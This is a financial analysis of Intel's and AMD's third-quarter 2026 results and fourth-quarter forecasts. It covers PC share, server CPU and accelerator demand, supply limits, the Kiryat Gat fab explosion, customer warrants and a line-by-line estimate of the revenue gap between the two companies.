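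### Whether AMD is taking PC sales from Intel

The third-quarter results suggest that AMD gained ground. Its client business took 27% of the two companies' combined PC revenue, up from 24% a year earlier. (This counts all of CCPG as PC revenue, so it slightly understates AMD's share.)

But revenue share is a weak test of market share, because it goes up if AMD sells pricier chips, even if the number of PCs with AMD processors stays the same. TechSpot reports that AMD's client growth came mainly from Ryzen mobile processors, which go into laptops and mini PCs, rather than from desktop chips. Strong sales of expensive laptop processors could raise AMD's revenue without adding many customers.

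Inventories could also distort the comparison. If PC makers bought more AMD processors in the third quarter than they needed, some of AMD's growth will reverse when they cut their orders. Unit figures, such as those from Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments, would remove the effect of prices but not of inventories. A gain in units lasting several quarters would be much stronger evidence that AMD was taking customers from Intel.

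AMD's gain in client revenue share is too small to explain why it expects to overtake Intel. If AMD's share had stayed at the 24% it held a year earlier, its client revenue would have been about $0.25 billion lower in the third quarter. Even if Intel had received all of that money, the gap between the companies would have changed by only $0.5 billion of the $4.6 billion swing that the two forecasts imply.

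### The PC market in 2027

Neither company is counting on an early recovery. Intel's David Zinsner expects the slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. Tan expects current conditions to last until memory supplies and prices begin to return to normal, and Intel does not expect the memory shortage to improve in 2027. The memory maker SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to TechSpot. AMD is planning for a double-digit percentage fall in the PC market in 2027, broadly in line with Intel's forecast of about 10%.

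Both companies hope that new processors will help. AMD expects to do better than the market, with new Ryzen chips and more sales to businesses. Business demand may be steadier than consumer demand, but Tan's comments about IT budgets suggest that the price increases are affecting businesses too.

Intel is preparing a PC processor called Nova Lake. Tan expects it to have about twice as many design wins as its predecessor, Panther Lake, had at launch. A design win is a PC maker's decision to use a chip in a particular model. More design wins give Intel a chance to sell more processors, but sales will still depend on how many of those PCs people buy.

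AMD expects PCs to become a smaller part of its business. Hu said data centers should bring in more than 80% of AMD's revenue in 2027. That would leave less than 20% for client, gaming and other products, down from 36% in the third quarter of 2026.

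## Intel's data center business and its limited supply

Intel's data center revenue is growing faster than at any time in the past 15 years, but Intel expects its PC revenue to fall by more than the data center business can add. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at the Data Center and AI group (DCAI), which sells mainly Xeon server processors, was $7.3 billion, up 78% from a year earlier and 17% from the second quarter. The group could have sold more if Intel had been able to make enough chips.

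### Why the growth does not lift the forecast

DCAI's revenue rose about $3.2 billion year over year, while Intel's total rose a little under $3 billion, so revenue from the rest of the company fell. DCAI now accounts for 44% of Intel's revenue, up from about 30% a year earlier.

It is also Intel's most profitable business. DCAI's operating profit was about $3 billion, or 42% of its revenue, according to 李 (2026), in *英特尔盘后大跌23%，第四季度业绩指引低于预期*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The PC group, CCPG, made 28%. (Both margins depend on the prices Intel Foundry charges them.)

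Intel's David Zinsner expects DCAI revenue to grow about 15% sequentially in the fourth quarter, according to a summary of the earnings call by 杨 (2026), *英特尔电话会：AI服务器需求持续超越供应，PC市场短期承压，2026年为投资之年*. That would bring it to about $8.4 billion. The table shows this alongside the 20% fall Intel expects in client sales, applied to all of CCPG.

| Change in revenue | Second to third quarter | Third to fourth quarter, expected |
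|---|---|---|
| DCAI | +$1.1 billion | about +$1.1 billion |
| CCPG | −$0.8 billion | about −$1.6 billion |
| Both together | +$0.3 billion | about −$0.5 billion |

On these figures, DCAI adds the same amount in both quarters. Intel's forecast is lower because the expected drop in PC revenue is twice as large.

The 15% figure comes from a second-hand summary and is hard to reconcile with Intel's guidance. If CCPG's revenue falls 20% and Intel's remaining revenue stays at about $1.1 billion, 15% growth at DCAI would bring total revenue to $16.0 billion, the top of the range. DCAI would need to grow only about 8% for Intel to reach the $15.5 billion midpoint. Intel may instead expect a steeper fall in PC revenue, since 李 puts the expected decline at more than 20%. The decline would have to be about 26% to fit both the midpoint and 15% growth at DCAI.

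It is more certain that DCAI will grow than by how much. With CCPG down 20%, DCAI would grow by about 1% even if Intel's total revenue were $15.0 billion, the bottom of its range.

### What the business sells

Xeon processors bring in most of DCAI's revenue. The main current product is Granite Rapids, which Intel makes on its Intel 3 process. Intel's Lip-Bu Tan described it as one of the company's fastest server products to reach high volume. Clearwater Forest, the first server processor on the newer 18A process, has begun shipping. *인텔 "서버 CPU 수요 급증에 생산능력 확대 주력"* (권, 2026) reports that Intel plans to follow them with Diamond Rapids in 2027 and Coral Rapids, on the 14A process, in 2028.

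DCAI also designs custom chips, which Intel calls purpose-built silicon, for customers who want a processor for one job. Revenue from these chips rose more than 50% from the second quarter and more than doubled from a year earlier. Intel expects it to triple within three years, according to 杨. Without a dollar figure for this revenue, it is unclear how much custom chips contributed to DCAI's $3.2 billion increase.

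Intel's AI accelerator business is still mostly a plan. In October 2025, Intel announced Crescent Island, a graphics processor (GPU) for inference, which means running an AI model after it has been trained. Nvidia dominates the accelerator market, and Intel has only a small share. DCAI's current growth therefore depends on general-purpose processors, while AMD also sells accelerators.

Some of that growth probably comes from higher prices or more expensive models. Intel expects the industry's server CPU shipments to rise by more than 30% in 2026, according to 东方财富网's *英特尔：服务器CPU供不应求 预计出货量将在2026年和2027年均增长超过30%* (2026). If Intel's own shipments had risen 30% in the year to the third quarter, its revenue per processor, including revenue from custom chips, would have needed to rise about 37% to produce 78% growth. Intel's shipments probably didn't grow much faster than that, because it was short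 of chips and, according to 全天候科技's *英特尔暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期，以色列工厂爆炸，PC需求疲软，AI芯片供应受限* (2026), is still losing server market share to AMD.

### Why AI agents need server CPUs

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a fault in some software, fixing it and testing the result. The model runs mainly on accelerators, which do huge numbers of similar calculations at once. Between the model's steps, the agent has to run code, search files and query databases. CPUs handle this work better because each operation often depends on the result of the last. Tan said on the earnings call that GPUs are strong at large-scale calculation, while CPUs deal efficiently with decisions and choices.

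A chatbot that answers a single question uses the CPU for little more than passing text to and from the model, but an agent that edits a program and tests it fifty times needs far more CPU time. The extra CPU work doesn't replace accelerators, because the agent still calls the model at each step.

Martin writes that autonomous agents are creating a need for one CPU for every GPU. For example, an operator with 10,000 GPUs that had planned one CPU for every four GPUs would need 10,000 CPUs instead of 2,500, even if it bought no more GPUs.

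Tan thinks this could expand the server CPU market to more than $200 billion over the next five years. The estimate depends on how many agents people will use and how many agents each CPU can serve. Tan said that even conservative assumptions for both imply a very large market. But neither number is known, and software improvements could quickly increase the number of agents each CPU can serve. If that number doubled, the same agents would need half as many CPUs. Intel would also have to share the market with AMD and others.

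Demand is uneven for now. Intel says it is strong among hyperscalers (the largest cloud data center operators), neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) and ordinary businesses. But a senior executive at a US systems integrator, which assembles Intel-based systems for businesses, told Martin that he had not seen the shortages Intel describes. He suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had secured enough processors for customers like his, while hyperscalers would take everything Intel had. His customers are not yet building data centers for autonomous agents, but he expects them to need more CPUs as they run more AI on their own premises.

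The heaviest agent demand therefore seems to come from a small group of very large buyers. They can buy all the processors Intel makes, but a change in the spending plans of a few of them would affect Intel quickly.

### What limits supply

In September, Tan said Intel could supply only about half of the processors its customers wanted, according to Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Can Fill Only Half its CPU Orders*. That may overstate the shortage, since buyers who expect only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But even a much smaller shortfall matters to the comparison with AMD, because another $1.5 billion of server sales in the fourth quarter, about a fifth of DCAI's third-quarter revenue, would bring Intel's midpoint level with AMD's.

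The main constraint is Intel 3, the process used to make Granite Rapids. Tan named two problems with it, yield and cycle time. Yield is the share of chips that work. Raising it from 60% to 66%, for example, would give Intel 10% more working chips from the same number of wafers. Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to pass through the factory. A plant with 10,000 wafers in progress and a cycle time of 100 days completes 100 wafers a day. With the same number in progress and a cycle time of 90 days, it would complete about 111 a day.

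Both measures are improving, and Intel produced more Intel 3 wafers in the third quarter than it had expected, according to 李. Tan is still not satisfied and said he was "demanding significant execution from the team."

Intel is also short of capacity on an older process, Intel 7, which some reports call 10-nanometer because it belongs to that generation. Customers still buy the two earlier Xeon processor families made on it, Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, so Intel cannot simply close the old production lines and use the space for newer chips. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*, described the process as capacity-constrained even before Intel disclosed how long its Israeli plant would be shut.

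Finished chips then need packaging, which includes mounting them on a substrate, a small layered board that connects a chip to the rest of the computer and carries its power and signals. Intel builds its latest Xeons from several pieces of silicon and links them with a technology called EMIB, which places tiny silicon bridges inside the substrate. EMIB requires an advanced organic substrate, and Tan said the whole industry is short of them.

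A processor needs both working silicon and a substrate, so the scarcer of the two limits how many Intel can ship. If Intel had enough silicon for 100,000 processors but substrates for only 80,000, it could ship 80,000. Better yields on Intel 3 would then add to its unfinished stock until more substrates arrived. Intel depends on outside suppliers for substrates, so it can't solve this problem in its own factories alone.

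New capacity also takes time, because Intel must order and install machines, adjust the process until yields are good enough, and then wait months for the first wafers to pass through the factory. Intel has expanded Intel 3 production at its plant in Leixlip, Ireland, and is preparing to use the same process in Oregon, but the Oregon lines will not start until the second half of 2027. It has also begun moving equipment into Fab 62 in Arizona, which is due to start in 2028.

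After August's share sale, money is not the immediate obstacle to increasing Intel's supply. Tan expects purchase commitments for important components to rise significantly over the next several quarters. These commitments may help sooner than new factories because they can secure Intel a larger share of the substrates that suppliers already make.

### Why idle PC capacity does not solve the problem

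Intel expects PC makers to order far fewer processors in the fourth quarter, which could leave some of its machines idle while its server customers wait. Intel cannot easily use those machines to make more server chips, because each chip is designed for one manufacturing process, with its own sequence of hundreds of steps, mix of machines and rules for drawing circuits. Intel's newest PC processors use the 18A process, while its Granite Rapids server processors use Intel 3. To make Granite Rapids on 18A, Intel would have to redesign and retest it, which usually takes years. Converting an 18A line to Intel 3 would require changing some machines and requalifying the line, and Intel needs its 18A capacity for later products.

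Intel cannot convert all of its PC capacity to data center chips, because outside manufacturers make part of its PC range. If Intel orders less from them, they can sell the freed capacity to other customers.

Intel uses 18A for both its Clearwater Forest server processors and its Core Series 3 PC processors, so it could in principle make more Clearwater Forest chips if it needed fewer 18A wafers for PCs. But Core Series 3 is sold out, so that capacity is not idle. Clearwater Forest also needs EMIB substrates, which are scarce, and a customer that has designed its servers around Granite Rapids may not want a different processor.

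Intel 7 offers the better opportunity to shift production from laptop chips to server chips. Intel uses it for older laptop processors, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake, and for the server processors Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids. A fall in laptop orders could free wafers for server chips without a redesign, although Intel would still have to package and test the additional chips. In October, however, the explosion in Israel stopped production at a plant that makes all four processor lines.

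### How long the shortage may last

Zinsner expects server CPUs to remain in short supply across the industry through 2027 and into 2028. At Intel, he expects wafers and substrates to be tight in the first half of 2027 and supply to improve in the second half, when the Oregon lines are due to start.

The two forecasts are compatible because demand is growing too. Intel expects industry shipments to rise by more than 30% in 2026 and again in 2027. Two years of 30% growth would put 2027 shipments 69% above 2025 levels. Zinsner said shipments would grow even faster if supply allowed.

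Intel has reason to be cautious about its forecasts of data center demand. Zinsner said DCAI's 2026 revenue was on course to be nearly $10 billion higher than expected at the start of the year, according to 东方财富网. That error helps explain the shortage, because Intel chose much of its present capacity before it knew how many server chips it could sell. It also makes the end of the shortage uncertain, and demand could also fall short of the next forecast.

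A long shortage supports Intel's prices and makes it unlikely that factories making its server chips will stand idle. But customers who can't get a Xeon have a reason to buy AMD's EPYC instead, and some may not switch back once Intel has chips to sell.

### The explosion at Kiryat Gat

On October 14, 2026, an explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, southern Israel, killed two workers, Ilya Chechulin, 49, and Yakir Kosashvili, 35. A third was seriously injured and was still in hospital at the start of November. The neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading it from a truck, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes in *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant* that the resulting fire involved a toxic gas that chipmakers use to clean their equipment.

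Intel expressed regret and promised to cooperate with the investigation, but two days later it had still not said whether production was affected. It gave the first details on October 29, with its third-quarter results. Zinsner said the factory had been closed for about two weeks and that Intel expected to resume production by the end of that week. Globes noted on November 1 that he had not guaranteed this.

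Fab 28 makes both laptop and server chips, but Tan singled out the effect on fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometer server CPUs. The accident therefore reduced the supply of server chips, which were already in short supply.

全天候科技 reports Tan as saying that the data center business would have done better without the Israeli stoppage and the shortage of some materials. The explosion came 18 days after the third quarter ended, so of the two, only the shortage of materials can have held back that quarter's sales.

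Intel expects to lose $300 million of revenue and two points of gross margin in the fourth quarter, and a similar amount of revenue in the first quarter of 2027. The lost revenue would total about $600 million, roughly one week of DCAI's revenue.

In an interview with Reuters, Zinsner linked the $300 million to the revenue forecast and gave the two points of gross margin as a separate effect, as 박 (2026) relays in *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목*. Some reports instead call the $300 million lost profit. The confusion may come from the earnings call, where he spoke of "about a $300 million impact to the fourth quarter" without saying in that sentence what he was measuring.

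At the midpoint of its guidance, Intel expects a non-GAAP gross profit of about $5.9 billion. With $300 million more revenue and a margin of 40% instead of 38%, gross profit would be about $6.3 billion. The difference of about $0.4 billion is larger than the $300 million of missing revenue, so Intel must also expect higher costs, probably from spoiled wafers and the fixed costs of a factory while it was idle.

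A two-week closure can affect two quarters because chips take so long to make. When the plant stopped, it held wafers at every stage of production. Those near completion would have become fourth-quarter sales, and many of the earlier ones would have reached customers in the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* mentions six months of severe disruption in its headline, which refers to the two quarters of reduced shipments, not the length of the closure.

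The condition of those wafers was the largest unknown. Some production steps have to follow one another within a set time, and a wafer that waits too long can oxidize or become contaminated. Zinsner said Intel was still working out which wafers it could use and called the estimate for both quarters preliminary. If Intel has to scrap more wafers than it assumed, it will lose more revenue and have to start replacements on a process that was already short of capacity.

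## AMD's data center business and the growth its forecast needs

AMD expects $3.6 billion more revenue in the fourth quarter than in the third, with the growth coming from its data center business, which sells EPYC server processors and Instinct AI accelerators. That business had third-quarter revenue of $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier and 27% from the second quarter. To supply the whole $3.6 billion, its revenue would have to rise about twice as much in dollars as it did in the third quarter.

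### The third-quarter results

The table uses figures from Blackwood and from *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), CRN's article on AMD's earnings call.

| AMD's data center business | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Operating income | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
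| Operating margin | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| Share of AMD's revenue | 47% | 58% | 64% |

AMD's revenue rose $1.84 billion between the second and third quarters, and data centers accounted for about $1.83 billion of that increase. A small gain in embedded products, which are chips for cars, industrial machines and network equipment, offset a small drop in client and gaming.

Operating income grew faster than revenue. It rose $0.78 billion from the second quarter, or about 43 cents for each additional dollar of data center revenue. Some costs, such as chip design, don't rise with every chip sold.

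Analysts raised their third-quarter estimates for AMD after its August results, according to Sharma (2026) in *AMD postQ*, and AMD also beat those higher estimates.

Year-on-year growth was slightly slower than in the second quarter, when data center revenue more than doubled. But quarter-on-quarter growth, which matters more for the next forecast, has risen every quarter this year, and AMD's Lisa Su expects it to rise again. Another quarter of 27% growth would add about $2.3 billion. Adding the full $3.6 billion would require growth of about 42%.

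### How the revenue divides between EPYC and Instinct

AMD reports one revenue figure for its data center business and does not split it between EPYC server CPUs and Instinct. According to 钛媒体's *AMD的CPU时代，正在「落幕」*, AMD said on its earnings call that the fourth quarter will be the first in which data center AI revenue, which comes mainly from Instinct, exceeds server CPU revenue. EPYC was therefore still the larger line in the third quarter. If the two lines make up the whole data center business, EPYC brought in more than $4.3 billion that quarter and Instinct brought in less.

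Instinct has to go from less than half of data center revenue to more than half in the fourth quarter, so it has to provide more than half of that quarter's growth. If data center revenue grows by $3.6 billion, Instinct has to add at least $1.8 billion.

The table shows how much more Instinct would need if EPYC's lead were larger. These are calculations, not figures from AMD, and they assume that data centers add exactly $3.6 billion.

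| EPYC's share in the third quarter | EPYC revenue | Instinct revenue | Growth Instinct needs to pass EPYC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.8 billion (42%) |
| 60% | $5.1 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.7 billion (78%) |
| 70% | $6.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.5 billion (137%) |

EPYC's share cannot have been much above 70%, because its revenue would then have to fall in the fourth quarter for Instinct to pass it. EPYC's third-quarter revenue was therefore between about $4.3 billion and $6.1 billion. The upper limit would be a little higher if PC revenue fell and data center revenue had to grow by more than $3.6 billion.

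### EPYC and the move to Venice

EPYC sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier. AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%.

Much of the cloud demand was for Turin, the fifth generation of EPYC. The largest cloud companies offer more than 540 instance types (sizes of virtual server that customers can rent) that run on it. Su said cloud companies also added EPYC capacity for AI agents, which need CPUs as well as accelerators. She pointed to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which more than 10 million people activated in its first six weeks, according to 东方财富网. Activations are a weak guide to processor demand because use ranges from trying an agent once to running it all day.

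AMD can also sell EPYC CPUs to customers that buy or design accelerators that compete with Instinct. An accelerator system needs a host CPU to prepare data and hand out work, and OpenAI chose Turin as the host for its first custom accelerators. AMD earns less from such a system than from one with both EPYC and Instinct chips.

AMD added dozens of first-time enterprise customers for EPYC in financial services, communications, retail and healthcare. Existing customers are also extending their use of EPYC from specific workloads to more of their infrastructure, according to 东方财富网.

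AMD began shipping Venice, its sixth-generation server processor, for revenue in the third quarter. Server makers have committed to building more than 240 server models with Venice, 20% more than with Turin, and the first should go on sale in the fourth quarter. These commitments aren't processor orders, so the 20% increase doesn't translate directly into sales.

Cloud companies are installing AMD's Venice processors in the fourth quarter and plan to start renting them out in early 2027. AMD gets its revenue earlier, when the cloud companies buy the processors.

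AMD also has a rack built around Venice, called Helion, a reference design that server makers can follow. Its all-CPU version holds up to 144 Venice processors, each of which can run about 512 threads (streams of instructions) at once, for a total of nearly 74,000. The first Helion systems ship in the fourth quarter. Helion is separate from the similarly named Helios, AMD's rack for AI accelerators.

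### Instinct, Helios and their customers

The newest Instinct GPUs, the MI450 series, include the MI455X for large AI models and the MI430X for supercomputers. The MI455X matters most to the fourth-quarter forecast. LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer that will use the MI430X, is not due to start until the second half of 2027.

AMD began shipping the MI455X accelerator in volume in the third quarter. Each Helios rack contains 72 of them, 18 Venice CPUs and the networking that connects them, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026). The networking lets the accelerators share the work of a model too large for one chip.

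Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running AI models and other workloads on their first Helios racks. Su expects deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and other manufacturers begin shipping the systems. She also said production of Venice, the MI450 series and Helios was still at an early stage. AMD's forecast therefore relies heavily on products it has sold in volume for only a few months.

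The customers' longer-term plans are much larger. AMD's *AAI 2026*, a statement from July, describes an agreement for Anthropic to install up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X accelerators in Helios racks. Data center operators often measure their plans in power because electricity limits how much equipment they can run. If each rack and its cooling used 200 kilowatts, 2 gigawatts would power 10,000 racks, or 720,000 accelerators. That is a maximum, so Anthropic may install less. In the same statement, OpenAI expected to start using Helios in the fourth quarter and to install racks faster during 2027, so most of its purchases probably fall outside the current forecast.

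AMD depends on a few very large buyers, some of which are also developing their own chips. OpenAI has its custom accelerators. 罗 (2026) reports in *AMD涨近7%，Q3营收同比增长45%至134亿美元，数据中心收入近翻倍* that Anthropic has formed a 15-person hardware team, which uses its Claude models to speed up chip design. That project is unlikely to affect AMD's sales this year, since a new chip usually takes years to reach volume production.

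Software is another obstacle. Developers have written much of their AI code for Nvidia's accelerators, and moving it to AMD's ROCm software takes engineering time. Su said one Anthropic engineer used Claude to get the company's latest model running on a rack of older MI355X accelerators in a weekend. If that experience is typical, customers can adopt AMD's chips with less engineering work than before, though they could also leave more easily.

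### Why a rack brings in more revenue than its chips

A rack's price covers more than its processors. Suppose an accelerator sells for $100 and a server CPU for $40 (both prices are invented). The 72 accelerators and 18 CPUs in a Helios rack would sell for $7,920. If the switches, cables, power supplies, cooling equipment and cabinet add $2,080, the rack sells for $10,000, or 26% more than the processors alone.

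AMD records the full $10,000 as revenue only if it sells the complete rack. If Dell buys the chips from AMD, builds the rack and sells it, Dell records the price of the rack and AMD records only the price of the parts it supplied.

The additional revenue usually has a lower profit margin. Supermicro, which builds AI servers from other companies' chips, had a non-GAAP gross margin of 12.8% in its latest quarter, compared with AMD's 56%. If AMD earned a gross margin of 55% on the processors in the example and 12.8% on everything else, selling the complete rack would raise its gross profit from $4,356 to $4,622 but lower its gross margin from 55% to 46%.

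This may be one reason AMD expects its gross margin to slip to about 55% in the fourth quarter, and the cost of memory for accelerators may be another. Analysts had expected 55.3%, according to *AMD盘后涨近7%，Q3财报及业绩展望均超预期* (杨, 2026).

### Why the delivery date matters

Under US accounting rules, a company records a sale when the customer takes control of the product, which often happens on delivery. AMD's fourth quarter ends on December 26, so a rack sale counts toward the $17 billion if the customer takes control on December 23, but toward the first quarter of 2027 if that happens on December 28.

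The timing of revenue is harder to predict when AMD sells complete racks than when it sells separate chips. A rack needs all its parts, so one missing switch can delay the sale of 72 accelerators. At an assumed $3 million a rack, a delay to 170 racks would move $0.51 billion of revenue into the next quarter, enough to take AMD from the midpoint of its guidance range to the bottom.

When a server maker builds the rack, AMD can usually record revenue earlier, when it delivers the chips to the manufacturer. Some racks that customers install in the fourth quarter may therefore contain chips whose revenue AMD recorded in the third. Helios deployments are a useful sign of demand, but they do not match AMD's quarterly revenue exactly.

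### Whether AMD can get enough parts

AMD relies on TSMC for wafers and much of its advanced packaging. It also needs substrates and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed close to an accelerator so the accelerator can read data quickly. The main HBM manufacturers also supply memory to PC makers, so the AI demand that hurts AMD's PC business also raises the cost of its accelerators.

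杨 reports for the Chinese technology site DoNews that Su told investors AMD can meet demand for AI chips, but 东方财富网 reports that management acknowledged that demand exceeds supply. Both could be true if AMD has enough parts for its planned deliveries but customers want to buy more.

According to Kovar, Su said AMD was working with its partners to secure more wafers, substrates, packaging and memory. AMD had obtained more supply since its last outlook in August, although she gave no quantities for TSMC or the memory makers.

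AMD's inventory, which has risen to $11.5 billion mainly to prepare for data center sales, is more concrete evidence. At the midpoint of AMD's guidance, a 55% gross margin implies a cost of sales of about $7.65 billion, so AMD holds enough stock, by value, for about one and a half quarters. But some of that stock is unfinished chips and products for other markets, and extra stock of one part can't make up for a shortage of another.

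The inventory also ties up cash. AMD's free cash flow was $554 million in the third quarter, about half of the $1.05 billion that analysts expected. It fell 64% from a year earlier, which 罗 attributes to higher inventory, capital spending and receivables (money customers owe for products they have already received). Rising receivables are normal when sales grow quickly, but they mean that AMD has yet to collect some of the revenue it has reported.

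### Why AMD's data center lead is not a lead in server CPUs

AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, $1.2 billion more than the $7.3 billion reported by Intel's DCAI group. AMD's total includes Instinct accelerators, while most of DCAI's revenue comes from Xeon processors, so the totals cannot be used to compare the two companies' server CPU sales.

If EPYC revenue was $4.3 billion to $6.1 billion, it was $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion less than DCAI's $7.3 billion. Xeon revenue was also below $7.3 billion, because DCAI sells custom chips and other products. Intel probably still led in server CPUs, because AMD could have matched it only if DCAI's non-Xeon products brought in at least $1.2 billion, about a sixth of DCAI's revenue.

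These estimates give AMD about 37% to 45% of the two companies' combined server revenue, if all of DCAI's revenue counts as CPU revenue. AMD's share of units sold could be lower if its processors are more expensive than Intel's. The comparison also leaves out server CPUs based on designs from Arm, such as those from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

AMD is gaining on Intel. EPYC revenue more than doubled in a year when DCAI's revenue grew 78%, so AMD gained more than 2.5 percentage points of the combined revenue at any share within the estimated range. Su said AMD won revenue share, but some of the gain may reflect Intel's inability to fill its orders.

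Intel also made slightly more operating profit from data centers than AMD, about $3.0 billion compared with $2.9 billion, on less revenue. However, Intel's figure depends on the prices Foundry charges internally.

### How customer warrants affect revenue

AMD has given some large customers warrants to buy its shares at a fixed price. In October 2025, it granted OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys accelerators, AMD's share price reaches set targets and the companies meet other conditions. The 160 million shares equal nearly a tenth of AMD's current share count.

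When a customer earns warrants by buying products, accounting rules generally treat the warrants' value as a discount. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 for accelerators and earns warrants that were worth $100 when AMD granted them. AMD receives $1,000 in cash but reports $900 in revenue. If the accelerators cost $450 to make, AMD's gross margin is 50% instead of 55%. Existing shareholders bear the cost of the discount because they own a smaller percentage of the company once the customer uses its warrants to buy shares.

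A revenue forecast under these rules already allows for the discount, so subtracting it from AMD's $17 billion would count it twice. AMD's guidance for revenue, gross margin and operating expenses does not state the discount separately, so readers cannot calculate from those figures how much customers will pay for the products AMD expects to deliver.

The $1.097 billion warrant item in AMD's third-quarter results comes from revaluing some customer warrants and is separate from this discount. AMD records those warrants as a liability and has to revalue them when, for example, its share price changes. The revaluation affects GAAP net income but not revenue, non-GAAP profit or free cash flow, so subtracting it from third-quarter revenue would understate that revenue by 8%.

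### AMD's investment in Meta

Dina reports that AMD agreed in late October to invest $1 billion in Meta. Meta said at the same time that its Helios racks were running. AMD is buying a stake in its customer, unlike in a warrant deal, where the customer can become an AMD shareholder.

The objection to such deals is that a supplier can help create its own sales. If AMD gives a customer $1 billion and the customer spends it on AMD's chips, AMD reports $1 billion in revenue even though it supplied the money. The sale is real, since the customer receives the chips, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase the customer would have made anyway. Some of the sales may also stop if AMD stops investing.

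The objection is weaker for Meta than for a customer short of cash, because Meta spends many times $1 billion a year on data centers and can pay for AMD's products without help. AMD also receives an asset it may be able to sell later. Even if Meta spent the whole $1 billion on AMD products in the fourth quarter, the remaining $16 billion at the midpoint of AMD's forecast would still exceed Intel's $15.5 billion.

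On AMD's earnings call, an analyst asked whether customers would have the financing and land for about 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. Su replied that AMD had planned the expansion jointly with its customers, including the power and buildings they would need, and said "we know where the GPUs are going." Her answer addresses the risk that customers will buy accelerators they cannot install, but it leaves open how much of their spending AMD will help finance. That matters more for young AI companies that depend on investors' money than for Meta.

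## The gap added up by business line, and how firm it is

AMD's $1.5 billion lead over Intel at the midpoints is the net of a lead in data centers and a deficit in PCs and gaming. The estimates below put AMD's fourth-quarter revenue about $4.25 billion above Intel's in the first and about $2.76 billion below it in the second. These estimates are calculations, not company guidance, because neither company published a dollar forecast for each of its businesses.

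### An estimate for each business line

Intel expects client sales to fall by more than 20% from the third quarter, according to 李. The estimate applies a 20% drop, the low end, to all of CCPG, Intel's PC group. That would lower the group's revenue from $8.10 billion to $6.48 billion. If Intel's other revenue stays at $1.10 billion, that leaves $7.92 billion for DCAI, its data center group.

AMD gave no figure for PCs or gaming, so the estimate keeps AMD's client and gaming revenue at $3.72 billion and its embedded revenue at $1.11 billion. That leaves $12.17 billion of the $17 billion guidance for data centers. The third-quarter figures come from 李 for Intel and Blackwood for AMD.

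| Billions of dollars | Intel, third quarter | Intel, fourth-quarter estimate | AMD, third quarter | AMD, fourth-quarter estimate | AMD's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 7.32 | 7.92 | 8.55 | 12.17 | +4.25 |
| PCs and gaming | 8.10 | 6.48 | 3.72 | 3.72 | −2.76 |
| Other | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | +0.01 |
| **Total** | **16.51** | **15.50** | **13.38** | **17.00** | **+1.50** |

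(Rounding makes Intel's third-quarter lines add up to $0.01 billion too much.)

The two companies' "other" lines cancel out only by chance, since Intel's is mainly Mobileye and Foundry's outside customers, while AMD's is embedded chips. AMD's embedded revenue grew 29% in the year to the third quarter, so assuming no further growth is slightly cautious, but another 5% would add less than $0.1 billion.

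The estimate of AMD's data center revenue is its $17 billion guidance minus the estimates for its other businesses, so any error in those carries over. The estimate fits a forecast from AMD's earnings call, where Lisa Su said she expects data center revenue to more than double in 2026, according to 东方财富网. That revenue was about $16.6 billion in 2025 and about $21.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so doubling it would take at least $12.2 billion in the fourth quarter, almost exactly the estimate in the table. AMD therefore seems to expect its other businesses to bring in about as much as they did in the third quarter, or a little less.

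The estimate for Intel's data center business (DCAI) is less certain. It is half a billion dollars below what David Zinsner's forecast of 15% growth would imply.

### How much the PC assumptions matter

Both totals are fixed at their midpoints, so changing the PC assumption shifts revenue between business lines but leaves the $1.5 billion gap unchanged. For example, if Intel's PC revenue falls more steeply, its DCAI revenue must be higher for Intel to reach $15.5 billion.

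A fall of about 26% at CCPG would be consistent with 15% growth at DCAI. AMD's PC revenue could fall too. According to Kovar, Su said AMD was matching its shipments to final sales, so AMD will sell fewer chips to PC makers if consumers buy fewer PCs. The table shows how AMD's data center lead changes under each combination.

| AMD's data center lead | AMD client and gaming flat | Down 10% | Down 20% |
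|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CCPG down 20% | $4.25 billion | $4.62 billion | $4.99 billion |
| Intel CCPG down 26% | $3.76 billion | $4.13 billion | $4.50 billion |

The larger leads are harder for AMD to achieve. To reach $17 billion in total revenue, its data center revenue would have to grow 42% in one quarter if client and gaming revenue held steady, or 51% if client and gaming revenue fell 20%.

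In a harsher test, the totals can change. If AMD's data center revenue is $12.17 billion but its client and gaming revenue falls 20%, its total would be $16.26 billion, below the bottom of its range. If Intel's DCAI revenue also grows 15% while CCPG revenue falls only 20%, Intel's total would be $15.99 billion. AMD would still finish ahead, but by less than $0.3 billion.

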